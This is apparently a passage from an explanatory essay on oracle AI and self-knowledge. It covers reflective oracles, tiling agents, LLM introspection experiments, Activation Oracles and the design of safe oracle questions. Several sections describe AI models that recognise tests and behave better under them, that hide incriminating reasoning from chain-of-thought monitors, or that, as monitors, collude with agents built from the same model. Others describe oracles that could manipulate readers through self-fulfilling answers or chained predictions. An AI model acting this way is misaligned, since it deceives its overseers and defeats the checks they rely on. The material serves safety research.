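- If M outputs 1 with a probability less than p, the oracle always answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random.

Now suppose M queries the oracle about its own output with p = 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were more than 1/2, M would output 1 less than half the time. The second rule would then require the oracle always to answer 0, making q = 0. If q were less than 1/2, the first rule would make q = 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2. M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

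The oracle can still give useful information about M. If someone asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than 0.3, the oracle always answers yes, and for 0.6 it always answers no. By varying the threshold p, the asker can estimate the true probability, which is 1/2, to any desired accuracy.

Randomising removes the logical contradiction, but the random answer is consistent only on average. Whenever M consults the oracle and gets the answer 1, it outputs 0, so anyone who took that particular answer as a prediction would be wrong. The same problem arises with the bridge whose drivers react against every forecast. An oracle could toss a coin to decide whether to announce that a jam is likely or unlikely. The chance of a jam would be 50% before the toss, but it would fall to 20% if the oracle announced that a jam was likely and rise to 80% if it announced that a jam was unlikely,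 so either announcement would mislead drivers.

### What the existence theorem establishes

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that at least one oracle follows these rules for every program and every p. They treat the full list of the oracle's answer probabilities and all the programs' output probabilities as a single point in an infinite-dimensional space. The rules determine which new lists are acceptable responses to a given list. A generalisation of Brouwer's theorem, the result economists used to show that correct public forecasts can exist, shows that some list is an acceptable response to itself. The proof can handle jumps because the oracle may give any answer when the probability is exactly p.

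The theorem allows an agent to be an ordinary part of the world it reasons about. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, which the agent values at 1 and 0.75. The agent defines a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The oracle answers 0, so the agent takes action 0, the better one. A choice this simple doesn't require an oracle, but the method also works when the payoffs depend on other agents that use the same oracle. These agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, for example, each agent plays heads half the time.

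The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they play. If two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, both can keep left, both can keep right, or each can choose at random. Each of these equilibria corresponds to a different reflective oracle, although random choices cause a collision half the time. The same kind of choice arose with the bank, where two forecasts were self-consistent.

The original proof also didn't provide a way to find such an oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, gave a procedure that approximates one. It lists all possible questions, and at stage k it considers rough answers to the first k. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps, rejects any set of answers that these runs contradict, and refines the rest. The approximations eventually get arbitrarily close to a reflective oracle, but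 the user never knows when they are close enough. Leike and colleagues also showed that no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, and that such an oracle can't be used to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, because the rules constrain its answers too little when a program might not stop.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Most theories of ideal agents place the agent outside its world. The best-known such agent is AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain an exact copy of it. A version with access to a reflective oracle can consider environments that contain exact copies of itself.

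A variant called Self-AIXI, proposed in 2023, is also uncertain about what it will do next. It predicts its later actions from a model of its own behaviour instead of planning them. Suppose one treatment is worth 10 if the agent orders a follow-up test tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, while another is worth 5 either way. An agent that plans to order the test, and can count on doing so, picks the first treatment. But if Self-AIXI predicts only a 40% chance that it will order the test, it values the first treatment at 4 and picks the second.

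The 2023 results assumed that the agent's own strategy was among those it considered possible, but didn't include a set of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, used reflective oracles to construct one, so the agent's beliefs about itself can be consistent. They note gaps in the argument that such an agent would learn to act as well as AIXI. They also doubt that separate agents would all have the same reflective oracle, as the results about games require. Assuming a single oracle is more natural when one agent uses it to model both itself and its surroundings.

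*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a theory of agents that predict their own actions together with their observations. Such an agent can treat its own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two AI systems play a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer earns 5 and the other nothing. If an agent believes that the other will make the same choice with probability q, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from betraying. Cooperation is then better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%, whereas an agent that considers only what its choice causes would betray even an exact copy of itself.

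The similarity could come from a shared origin, such as the same base model, or from two systems independently learning the same solution. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that favours simple explanations will start out expecting some connection between its own behaviour and the rest of the world, because a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated ones.

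They present cooperation as a benefit, and it would be when AI systems negotiate on behalf of different people. But it could be harmful where safety depends on systems acting independently. Hudson's competing predictors, for example, would lose their incentive to be honest if they expected their reports to match. A monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches might expect the agent's choices to match its own, and so cooperate with it. The theory describes idealised reward-seeking agents with more computing power than any real machine could have, so it doesn't show that trained models would reason this way. It does show that such agents can coordinate without communicating or making a mistake in their reasoning.

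These theories also assume unlimited computing power, which makes them hard to apply to a system that improves itself. An agent that can already compute everything it needs has no reason to build a faster successor. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to modelling an agent inside its world, but says it is unclear how that agent would treat repeated self-improvement.

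### Why a system cannot prove its successor right

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied self-improvement in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents". A property of an agent tiles if the agent has no motive to change it, so the property repeats from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. Someone building a safe AI that can rewrite itself would want its safety to tile.

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because a successor whose every move it could predict would hardly be an improvement. So it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves is true. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that in a purely logical system, trust in a successor would rest on this kind of proof.

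Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules it out. For any system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and any statement S:

If the system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S.

Suppose the AI could prove that if its successor proves a compound safe, then the compound is safe. By Löb's theorem, the AI could then already prove that the compound is safe, without having examined it. The same holds for the statement that the compound is not safe. An AI with consistent axioms therefore can't have such a guarantee for every statement, because it could then prove the compound both safe and unsafe.

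The AI can still check the successor's proofs one at a time, but then it has to keep up with everything the successor does. It can also prove the guarantee for a successor with weaker axioms. An AI that uses standard set theory, for example, can prove that every theorem of ordinary arithmetic is true. But if each version could trust only a weaker one, every rewrite would leave the AI able to prove less.

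### Trusting a successor without proof

Real decision-makers rarely have proofs. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities, but he didn't show that agents who reason this way would keep their properties. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport took up the idea in *Understanding Trust* (2025) and proved some first results, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

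Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. If the results depend only on its outward behaviour, then for any plan that involves rewriting itself, the agent could do equally well by behaving the same way without the rewriting, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one huge calculation settles everything in advance and no version of the agent has to trust another.

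A more realistic agent chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In the paper's example, somebody asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it presses red. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself to press green both times.

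Their strongest theorem assumes that problems like this don't arise. The agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision procedure, but doesn't have to know what that self will choose. Under several further, demanding assumptions, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of trust in a later self for agents that rely on proof. One of the assumptions is that each rewrite can change the response to only one situation and can't trigger further rewrites. Another is that the agent judges the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

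A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes that last assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choices by at most ε, its preference for rewriting itself can be no stronger than ε. The errors don't grow, but the agent will keep its properties only if learning reduces ε towards zero in every situation a rewrite could affect. Nobody has shown that a realistic learning system would do this.

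Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that an agent keeps the properties it has, including a badly chosen objective if it has one.

An oracle that only answers questions doesn't have to trust its successor, because people decide whether to build the successor. Byrnes suggested describing a self-unaware oracle to itself in the third person and asking it how scientists might improve such a system. The people who received the design would then have to decide, as a self-improving AI would, whether to trust a system whose answers they couldn't predict. Demski and colleagues count this among the main problems their theorems are meant to help with.

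## Asking a system about itself

A system that has a model of itself can answer questions about itself, and the answers might help people decide whether to trust it. If a system proposed a compound to a hospital, the hospital could ask how confident the system is, why it chose that compound, and what it will do next if the hospital agrees. If the system reported low confidence, the hospital would run more tests. If it said it had chosen the compound because it resembled an older drug, doctors could look up that drug's side effects. If it said it intended to order ten times the approved quantity, someone could stop it.

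Reports of confidence are the easiest to check, because nobody has to look inside the system. The hospital can collect every answer given with 70% confidence and see whether about 70% of them were right. If so, the figure is useful whatever process produced it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, cites studies in which large language models were reasonably well calibrated when researchers put the options in the right format. Another group trained GPT-3 to express its uncertainty in words, and the training carried over moderately well to new kinds of question. A good record on questions that people can settle is weaker evidence that the system's confidence is reliable when nobody can check the answer.

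Reasons leave no such record, and the hospital can compare a stated intention with the system's behaviour only after the system has acted.

### Accurate reports and grounded reports

Language models learn from text in which people explain their decisions, so they can write a plausible explanation for almost any answer. People also invent explanations of their own behaviour, as psychologists have known since the 1970s. Lindsey therefore counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

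- **Accuracy:** the description is correct.
- **Grounding:** the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** the model did not work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registered the fact about its state internally before or while reporting it.

A language model that describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for such models, is giving an accurate report. But it may have learned that sentence in training, in which case the report isn't grounded. The last condition excludes answers that a model gives without registering anything about its own state. For example, if researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" only because that word has become likely.

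To test for grounding, researchers change only the internal state. Suppose the hospital's model gives more weight to side effects when the patient is a child, and its developers train it to report that weight. It could learn to report a high weight whenever the question mentions a child. The report would usually be right, but it would be based on the question, not the weight. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this a causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. If researchers changed the weight inside the model and asked the same question, this report would stay the same, whereas a grounded one would change. Tang and colleagues found that ordinary training on correct self-reports led to such bypasses, while training on deliberately altered values made the reports more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data.

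A model can also learn to describe itself accurately without being trained to do so. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) followed a model as it learned a decision task. By one late checkpoint, its score on the task was 0.92 and the faithfulness of its self-descriptions had risen sharply to 0.83, though its training had never included self-reports. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to have particular tendencies, such as making risky decisions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that the models could then describe those tendencies when asked. This is encouraging for anyone worried about tendencies nobody intended. But it doesn't show that the models examined themselves, because the same training could have changed both the behaviour and the description.

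Someone who wants to know what a system will do may not need it to examine itself. In *Looking Inward* (2024), a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the first model could do this by running through the situation as if it were real. For the hospital, such a rehearsal would be nearly as good as introspection if the system behaves the same way when the situation is real. Other comparisons have found no advantage for a model reporting on itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of grammar in which models' stated judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

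### Putting a concept into the model

Lindsey's experiments on Anthropic's Claude models are the best-known test of grounding. The company first announced them in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). The experiments alter a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes at each layer between its input and its output.

To find the activations that represent a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when a prompt asked about bread and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers called a vector. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and then named the concept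 correctly.

At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so the result wasn't just a general bias towards yes.

These rates make a yes far more informative than a no. Suppose that researchers alter a system in half of all cases, and that it reports 20% of the alterations and never raises a false alarm. A yes would then be conclusive, while a no would lower the chance of an alteration only from 50% to about 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9). The results also depended heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the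 concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intentional. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect. The claim of intention therefore depended on an earlier internal state, as a grounded report should. But in the same reply, the model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

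### Replications and failures

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. When only coherent replies are counted, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 31.7%. Neither reported one in a few dozen trials without an injection. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

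Even the detections need careful interpretation, because the injections also led Qwen to answer yes to other questions. At one of the settings where it detected injections well, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time to an absurd question about someone injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the question about whether a thought had been injected, so a general tendency to answer yes doesn't explain the whole effect.

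Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. That suggests they respond to anything odd in their processing, whatever caused it. Such detection could still be useful, but a hospital couldn't use it to tell whether someone had tampered with its system or a doctor had asked a strange question.

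Smaller models have done worse. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Over more than 11,000 paired trials, the chance that an altered run got a higher detection score than an unaltered one was 0.5007, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The models contained the information they failed to report. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the alterations, a simple classifier reading the activations distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. A model that Ferrara trained to make the report classified all 200 test runs correctly. In another model, the yes-or-no answer never varied, but the model's stated confidence was lower after an alteration and separated the two kinds of run with a score of 0.647.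 *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar gap for a "pain state" that researchers put into models. The state changed the models' behaviour, and researchers could detect it at the point where an answer formed, but the models reported it no more often than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

*Latent Introspection* (2026), a study of the mechanism, helps to explain why results vary so much. The sign of an injection appeared in a model's middle layers and weakened in the last ones. Giving the model an explanation of how a model might detect an injection raised the detection rate to 39.9% and increased false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points.

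*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Google's Gemma3-27B detects injected disturbances to two groups of internal features. One group produces "no" as the default answer, and the other responds to disturbances and suppresses the first. Before its final stages of training, the model answered yes about 40% of the time whether or not anything had been injected. Those stages removed the false alarms but seem to have taught the model to deny having thoughts. When the researchers disabled its learned tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. A model's answer about its internal state therefore depends partly on how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

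### The part of a model that it can report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers looked for what distinguishes the information a model can report from the rest of the information it holds. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely, on average across 1,000 texts, to write it now or later. They call combinations of a few of these patterns the J-space. "Global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

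In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They then divided the activations that represent a concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. But when they swapped it for another concept's inside part, the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the outside part. When they also kept the new concept from re-entering the J-space, swapping the outside part had no effect.

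A model therefore cannot directly report most of what it computes. What it can report also depends on the question. When the researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, it correctly supplied one, but "adjective" did not appear in the J-space. The word appeared there only when they asked which part of speech came next, although the model used the same grammatical fact both times. Likewise, if a hospital asks why a system chose a compound, the answer might draw on what the question brings up and omit something that influenced the choice.

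The method is approximate. It mainly covers concepts that correspond to a single word or fragment, and most of the results come from one family of models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Training a system to describe itself may also affect its reasoning, and so change the system developers wanted to learn about. The Anthropic researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted.

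### Asking a second model instead

If a model's activations contain information that its own account leaves out, people could ask a different model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers run the first model on a text, record its activations, and pass them to the Activation Oracle with a question such as "What is the secret word?" This is one attempt at eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a system knows but doesn't report.

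Each Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine and then trains on about a million examples. Some ask about instructions the first model has received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and some require it to predict the words before or after the recorded activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other training had given secrets or new facts, a kind of model they had never seen:

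| What the Activation Oracle had to find | Correct answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that a model hints at but never states | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations |
| A hidden instruction that a model follows but doesn't reveal | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method of reading activations |
| Facts about fictional people, in open models | about 14% | about 5% without the special training |
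| Facts about fictional people, in Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | little difference between versions of the training |

The oracles were better than earlier methods but wrong in 41% to 86% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an Activation Oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. The asker therefore can't tell which answers to discard. The low scores for fictional people may be partly because the models had learned the facts weakly, since the models' own accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers reworded the questions as yes-or-no questions.

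*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the further problem that an oracle may reconstruct the text the first model was reading and answer from that. Its answer then reveals nothing that a reader of the text couldn't have worked out. The test with fictional people guards against this, because the text contained only a name.

An Activation Oracle doesn't show how it reached its answer, so people would be relying on one opaque model to explain another. In these tests, the researchers made each oracle from a version of the model that predated the secret, so the oracle had not learned to keep that secret. Developers would lose this advantage if a model had acquired an unwanted tendency before they copied it to make the oracle.

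### Models that recognise a test

Self-knowledge can also make a system harder to examine. Lindsey suggests that introspective awareness might help a model deceive people. A model that can represent its own situation may also recognise that it is being tested. Byrnes's self-unaware oracle would have no concept of itself as the subject of a test, but it couldn't report its confidence or plans either.

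Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 10% of real cases, 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests, and 1% of the tests it does. If it recognises one test in ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%. If a later version recognises nine in ten, they will measure 1.9%. The later version will appear almost five times safer, though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

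The Anthropic researchers found direct evidence that a model's recognising a test can affect the result. During some safety tests, the J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies it had not shown before. Removing them might have disturbed the model in other ways, but a tester who saw only the original answers would have had no reason to suspect a problem. This check requires access to the model's activations, which a hospital that buys the model as an online service would not normally have.

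### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. It works as a self-report that nobody has to request, but it is useful only as long as it reflects the computation that determines what the model does. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 in which they called monitoring the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents.

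OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI's more detailed report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could escape its monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions.

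That conclusion rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. In other tests, the company found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. That is a real improvement if the flags are equally reliable for both models. If they depend partly on reading the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra's chain of thought revealing less.

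OpenAI wrote that the results show the importance of developing ways to audit a model that go beyond its written reasoning. Ferrara's results support using methods that read activations, since a simple classifier found information that the models did not report. But that classifier only had to detect a change that the researcher had made and could label, and nobody has comparable labels for the real intentions of a model in use.

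## Choosing and wording the question

A hospital that rents a system online can't read the system's activations and has limited reason to trust its reports about itself, but the hospital can still decide what to ask. Asking "Will this compound pass its trial?" instead of "How do we cure this disease?" narrows the possible answers from any text at all to a yes or a no, which somebody can later compare with the trial's result.

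A question to an oracle has five parts that the asker can set. For a question about a single compound, the hospital could set them loosely or tightly:

| Part of the question | Loose version | Tight version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity asked about | Whether the compound works | Percentage of patients alive after one year |
| Conditions assumed | None | The hospital gives 200 patients the approved dose |
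| Permitted form of answer | Any text | A whole number from 0 to 100 |
| Date and rule for scoring | Whether the doctors like the answer | Squared error, on the day the trial ends |
| Who reads it | Everyone | Nobody who treats or assesses the patients until the trial ends |

Many published examples of such questions come from a contest on an internet forum. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for questions that would get useful work out of an oracle without increasing the risk. One $350 prize was for questions to a counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and another was for questions to a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a short list. The remaining $300 was for interesting ideas that didn't quite work.

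Entrants had to name the design, decide how long each run would last, and explain how to score the answer before the run ended. They could use an oracle only once per run and had to justify using several oracles. Many entries didn't meet these requirements. One person wanted to ask a low-bandwidth oracle "Can we trust you?", and someone pointed out that the entry included neither a list of possible answers nor a way to check them.

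### How each part can go wrong

A question can be precise and still be about the wrong thing. One entrant, who had been a forecaster in the Good Judgment Project tournament, recalled a question about whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most forecasters gave a low probability because they expected no lasting peace, and they scored badly when the countries signed a treaty that collapsed two days later. An oracle that predicted the brief treaty would have scored well, but its answer would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether the fighting would stop. Vaguer wording doesn't help, because an oracle asked whether a country will be "safe" in the asker's opinion has to predict that opinion.

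The scoring rule can also reward something the asker doesn't want. Another entrant proposed asking an oracle to name up to seven ingredients for a new material. People would then make the material, auction the rights to it, and score the oracle on the price. Someone suggested in reply that the oracle would score highest by inventing something obviously dangerous, because governments would bid to keep it away from one another.

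Wei Dai proposed having an oracle predict future news so that people could prepare for disasters. He noted that the oracle would not predict any disaster severe enough to destroy it or the machinery that scores it, because that prediction would never be scored. A forecast without disasters might therefore give people a false sense of security.

The permitted form of the answer matters because, as Holtman notes, an oracle with a lot of freedom in its phrasing may choose words that make the answer come true. A yes-or-no answer leaves much less room for this, and the right scoring rule can still make it informative. One entrant wanted to ask whether an earthquake would strike a certain area within a certain time. A "no" earns nothing. A "yes" earns 1/p − 1 if the earthquake happens and −1 if it doesn't, where p is a threshold that people choose in advance. If the true chance is q, the expected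 score for "yes" is

q(1/p − 1) − (1 − q) = q/p − 1,

which is positive only when q is greater than p. With p set at 0.1, the oracle gains 9 or loses 1, so it does best to answer "yes" whenever the chance is above 10%. A city could set p at the level of risk that would justify an evacuation. The entrant chose earthquakes because the oracle's answer can't cause one. A bank run would not be suitable.

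An oracle's score can also depend on who reads its answer and when. One entry asked an oracle to rank a million experiments by how much practical knowledge each would produce. A simple program would pick three at random, and researchers would carry them out without knowing how the oracle had ranked them. A panel would then rank the three, and the oracle would score only if its order matched the panel's. A random ranking would match one time in six. If the researchers knew which experiment the oracle had ranked highest, they might work harder on it or judge it more generously, and the oracle could take that into account. Afterwards the program would reveal the oracle's top ten experiments, in random order, and delete the rest of the list.

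### Asking what people would have produced

Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Wei Dai won the prize for the counterfactual oracle with a group of related entries. In one of them, the oracle predicts the highest-rated posts that would appear on an AI safety research forum during some future period if nobody saw its prediction. When an erasure hides the answer, a program compares the predicted posts with the real ones. Otherwise, researchers read the predicted posts immediately and can build on work that would have taken them months. The posts should be about as safe as anything else the researchers would have written.

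The hospital could use the same format. It would commit to having a group of specialists write a review of the disease whenever the oracle's answer is erased, and the rest of the time it would read the predicted review. This would save the specialists time, but the predicted review couldn't be much better than one they wrote themselves.

The automatic scorer is again a weak point. Wei Dai suggested using a machine-learning model to measure how similar the posts are, and acknowledged that the oracle might exploit it. Counting shared words would be harder to exploit, but a draft with the right vocabulary could score well even if it missed the discovery.

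The most important criticism was that another AI could have written some of the future posts to manipulate the people reading the prediction. Wei Dai replied that the oracle could predict a private forum instead. A participant called cousin_it then found a more general problem, starting from his own entry. In that entry, people promise that if the oracle's answer is erased, they will watch events for a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message.

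The oracle only forecasts what people would write, so nothing travels back in time. But suppose that on the sixth day of that week, people consult another oracle that also looks a week ahead. Their message can then include what they learned from it, which may depend on a third oracle, and so on. A chain of ten such oracles could relay a message from about two months ahead. If a hostile AI gained control anywhere along the chain, an accurate oracle would predict the message this AI wanted people to read, even though the oracle itself had no hostile aim.

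Participants in the discussion found a partial repair. Whenever an erasure hides an answer about the next week, people stop using oracles for a week. This breaks the chain, but it doesn't help if the hostile AI appears within the first week. Armstrong gave cousin_it $150 for finding the flaw.

An entry by Evan Hubinger tried to get answers beyond what people could work out alone. When the oracle's answer is erased, a person works out the answer with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle is scored on how well it predicted the person's answer. Wei Dai worried that the oracle would shape its answers to the smaller questions to make the final one easier to predict. Another participant described an extreme case in which the oracle answers every question with a persuasive argument for repeating that argument. If the person is persuaded, the prediction matches perfectly at every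 level. Paul Christiano objected that this style of reasoning starts from what would raise a score, not from which models training would produce.

### Asking the oracle to choose from a list

Wei Dai shared the low-bandwidth prize with William_S. Wei Dai proposed asking the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime now being planned or committed. The oracle would choose a map location and a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators would search there and investigate further only if they found enough evidence, and the oracle's reward would depend on how serious the crime was. Wei Dai wrote that this could support a "minimally intrusive police state". The format limits what the oracle can do to its readers, but it doesn't protect innocent people from being searched.

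William_S proposed using the oracle to criticise plans. People list possible objections to a plan, the oracle picks one, and people pick another at random. They spend equal time thinking about both, and the oracle earns its reward if they judge its choice more useful. A hospital could list 50 things that might go wrong with a trial and use the oracle's choice to decide which to investigate first. The oracle couldn't add a danger that wasn't on the list. An entrant who proposed a similar question conceded that it would reward apparent insight, which may differ from real insight.

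### Why "What should I ask you?" is risky

One entrant proposed asking the oracle for an ordered list of the questions people should ask, arguing that the oracle is best placed to judge which of its answers people would find useful. This argument is attractive because an asker who doesn't know what a superintelligence could discover may waste questions on small matters, and one good list would improve every later question.

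This request leaves almost every part of the question open. It gives a low-bandwidth oracle no set of permitted answers to choose from. If an erasure hides a counterfactual oracle's list, people have nothing to compare it with. "Useful" is undefined, and other words are no better. An "influential" answer, for example, could be dangerous. When a reader of the contest results wondered which question would have the most influential answer, another replied with a joke about building dangerous nanobots from household items.

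The request also undoes a protection. Armstrong's two designs limit the oracle's reward to a single run so that it can't gain by affecting later ones, but if the oracle chooses the next question, a single answer can affect many runs. A reply to the entry warned that a hostile system could use this to make people more vulnerable later, without getting them to do anything harmful at the time. For example, it could recommend a series of reasonable questions about automating the hospital's laboratory, each of which would leave fewer people checking its work. Looking for false statements in the list wouldn't reveal the problem, because questions make no claims.

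A safer version limits the oracle's options. The hospital's staff could write 20 questions and have a low-bandwidth oracle pick one. They would investigate that question and another chosen at random, then score the oracle on whether its choice proved more useful. However, the oracle could no longer suggest questions the staff hadn't thought of, which was the reason for consulting it.

### Rewriting the treatment request

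The hospital's original request was "How do we cure it?" The great advantage of this question is that the answer could be a treatment nobody has imagined. However, the hospital has not defined a cure, fixed a dose, limited the length of the answer or decided how to score it. Scoring the answer by the doctors' opinions rewards persuasion, while scoring it by what happens to patients means someone has to follow the advice before anyone can tell whether it was good.

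Asking "Which of these ten compounds will pass this trial?" avoids most of these problems. Choosing one of ten conveys only about 3.3 bits of information, so the answer can hardly contain a hidden message, and it can be checked against the trial's result on a known date. The hospital should add "none of them" to the list in case all ten would fail. It should also hide the choice from the staff who run the trial. The main remaining problem is the word "pass", because a compound that destroys bone marrow could still pass a trial that measures only tumour size. The ten compounds also may not include the cure.

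One entry in the contest avoids waiting for a trial by using results that already exist. Five years earlier, researchers had given 100 mice with cancer various treatments and recorded how long each one lived. The oracle writes a program that predicts a mouse's survival from a description of the mouse, its cancer and its treatment. The oracle's score depends on how accurate and how short the program is, and rewarding short programs keeps the oracle from submitting a copy of itself. Nothing the oracle writes can change how long those mice lived. But a program that predicts survival in mice may not predict it accurately in people.

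The third version of the request is "What would this team report after five years without AI help?" The team could design new compounds, so the answer isn't limited to an existing list, and the hospital would get five years of work at once. But scoring the answer would require funding the team and waiting five years. The oracle also has to predict the results of experiments nobody has done. If it can't, the most likely report may contain plausible but invented results. The predicted report also may not come from the team.

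### When an AI is the likely author

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses this kind of question for language models. It treats a language model as a predictor of the text that its developers' data collection would pick up. A prompt then works as a condition, because the model infers what kind of world would contain the prompt's text and predicts what would come next in that world.

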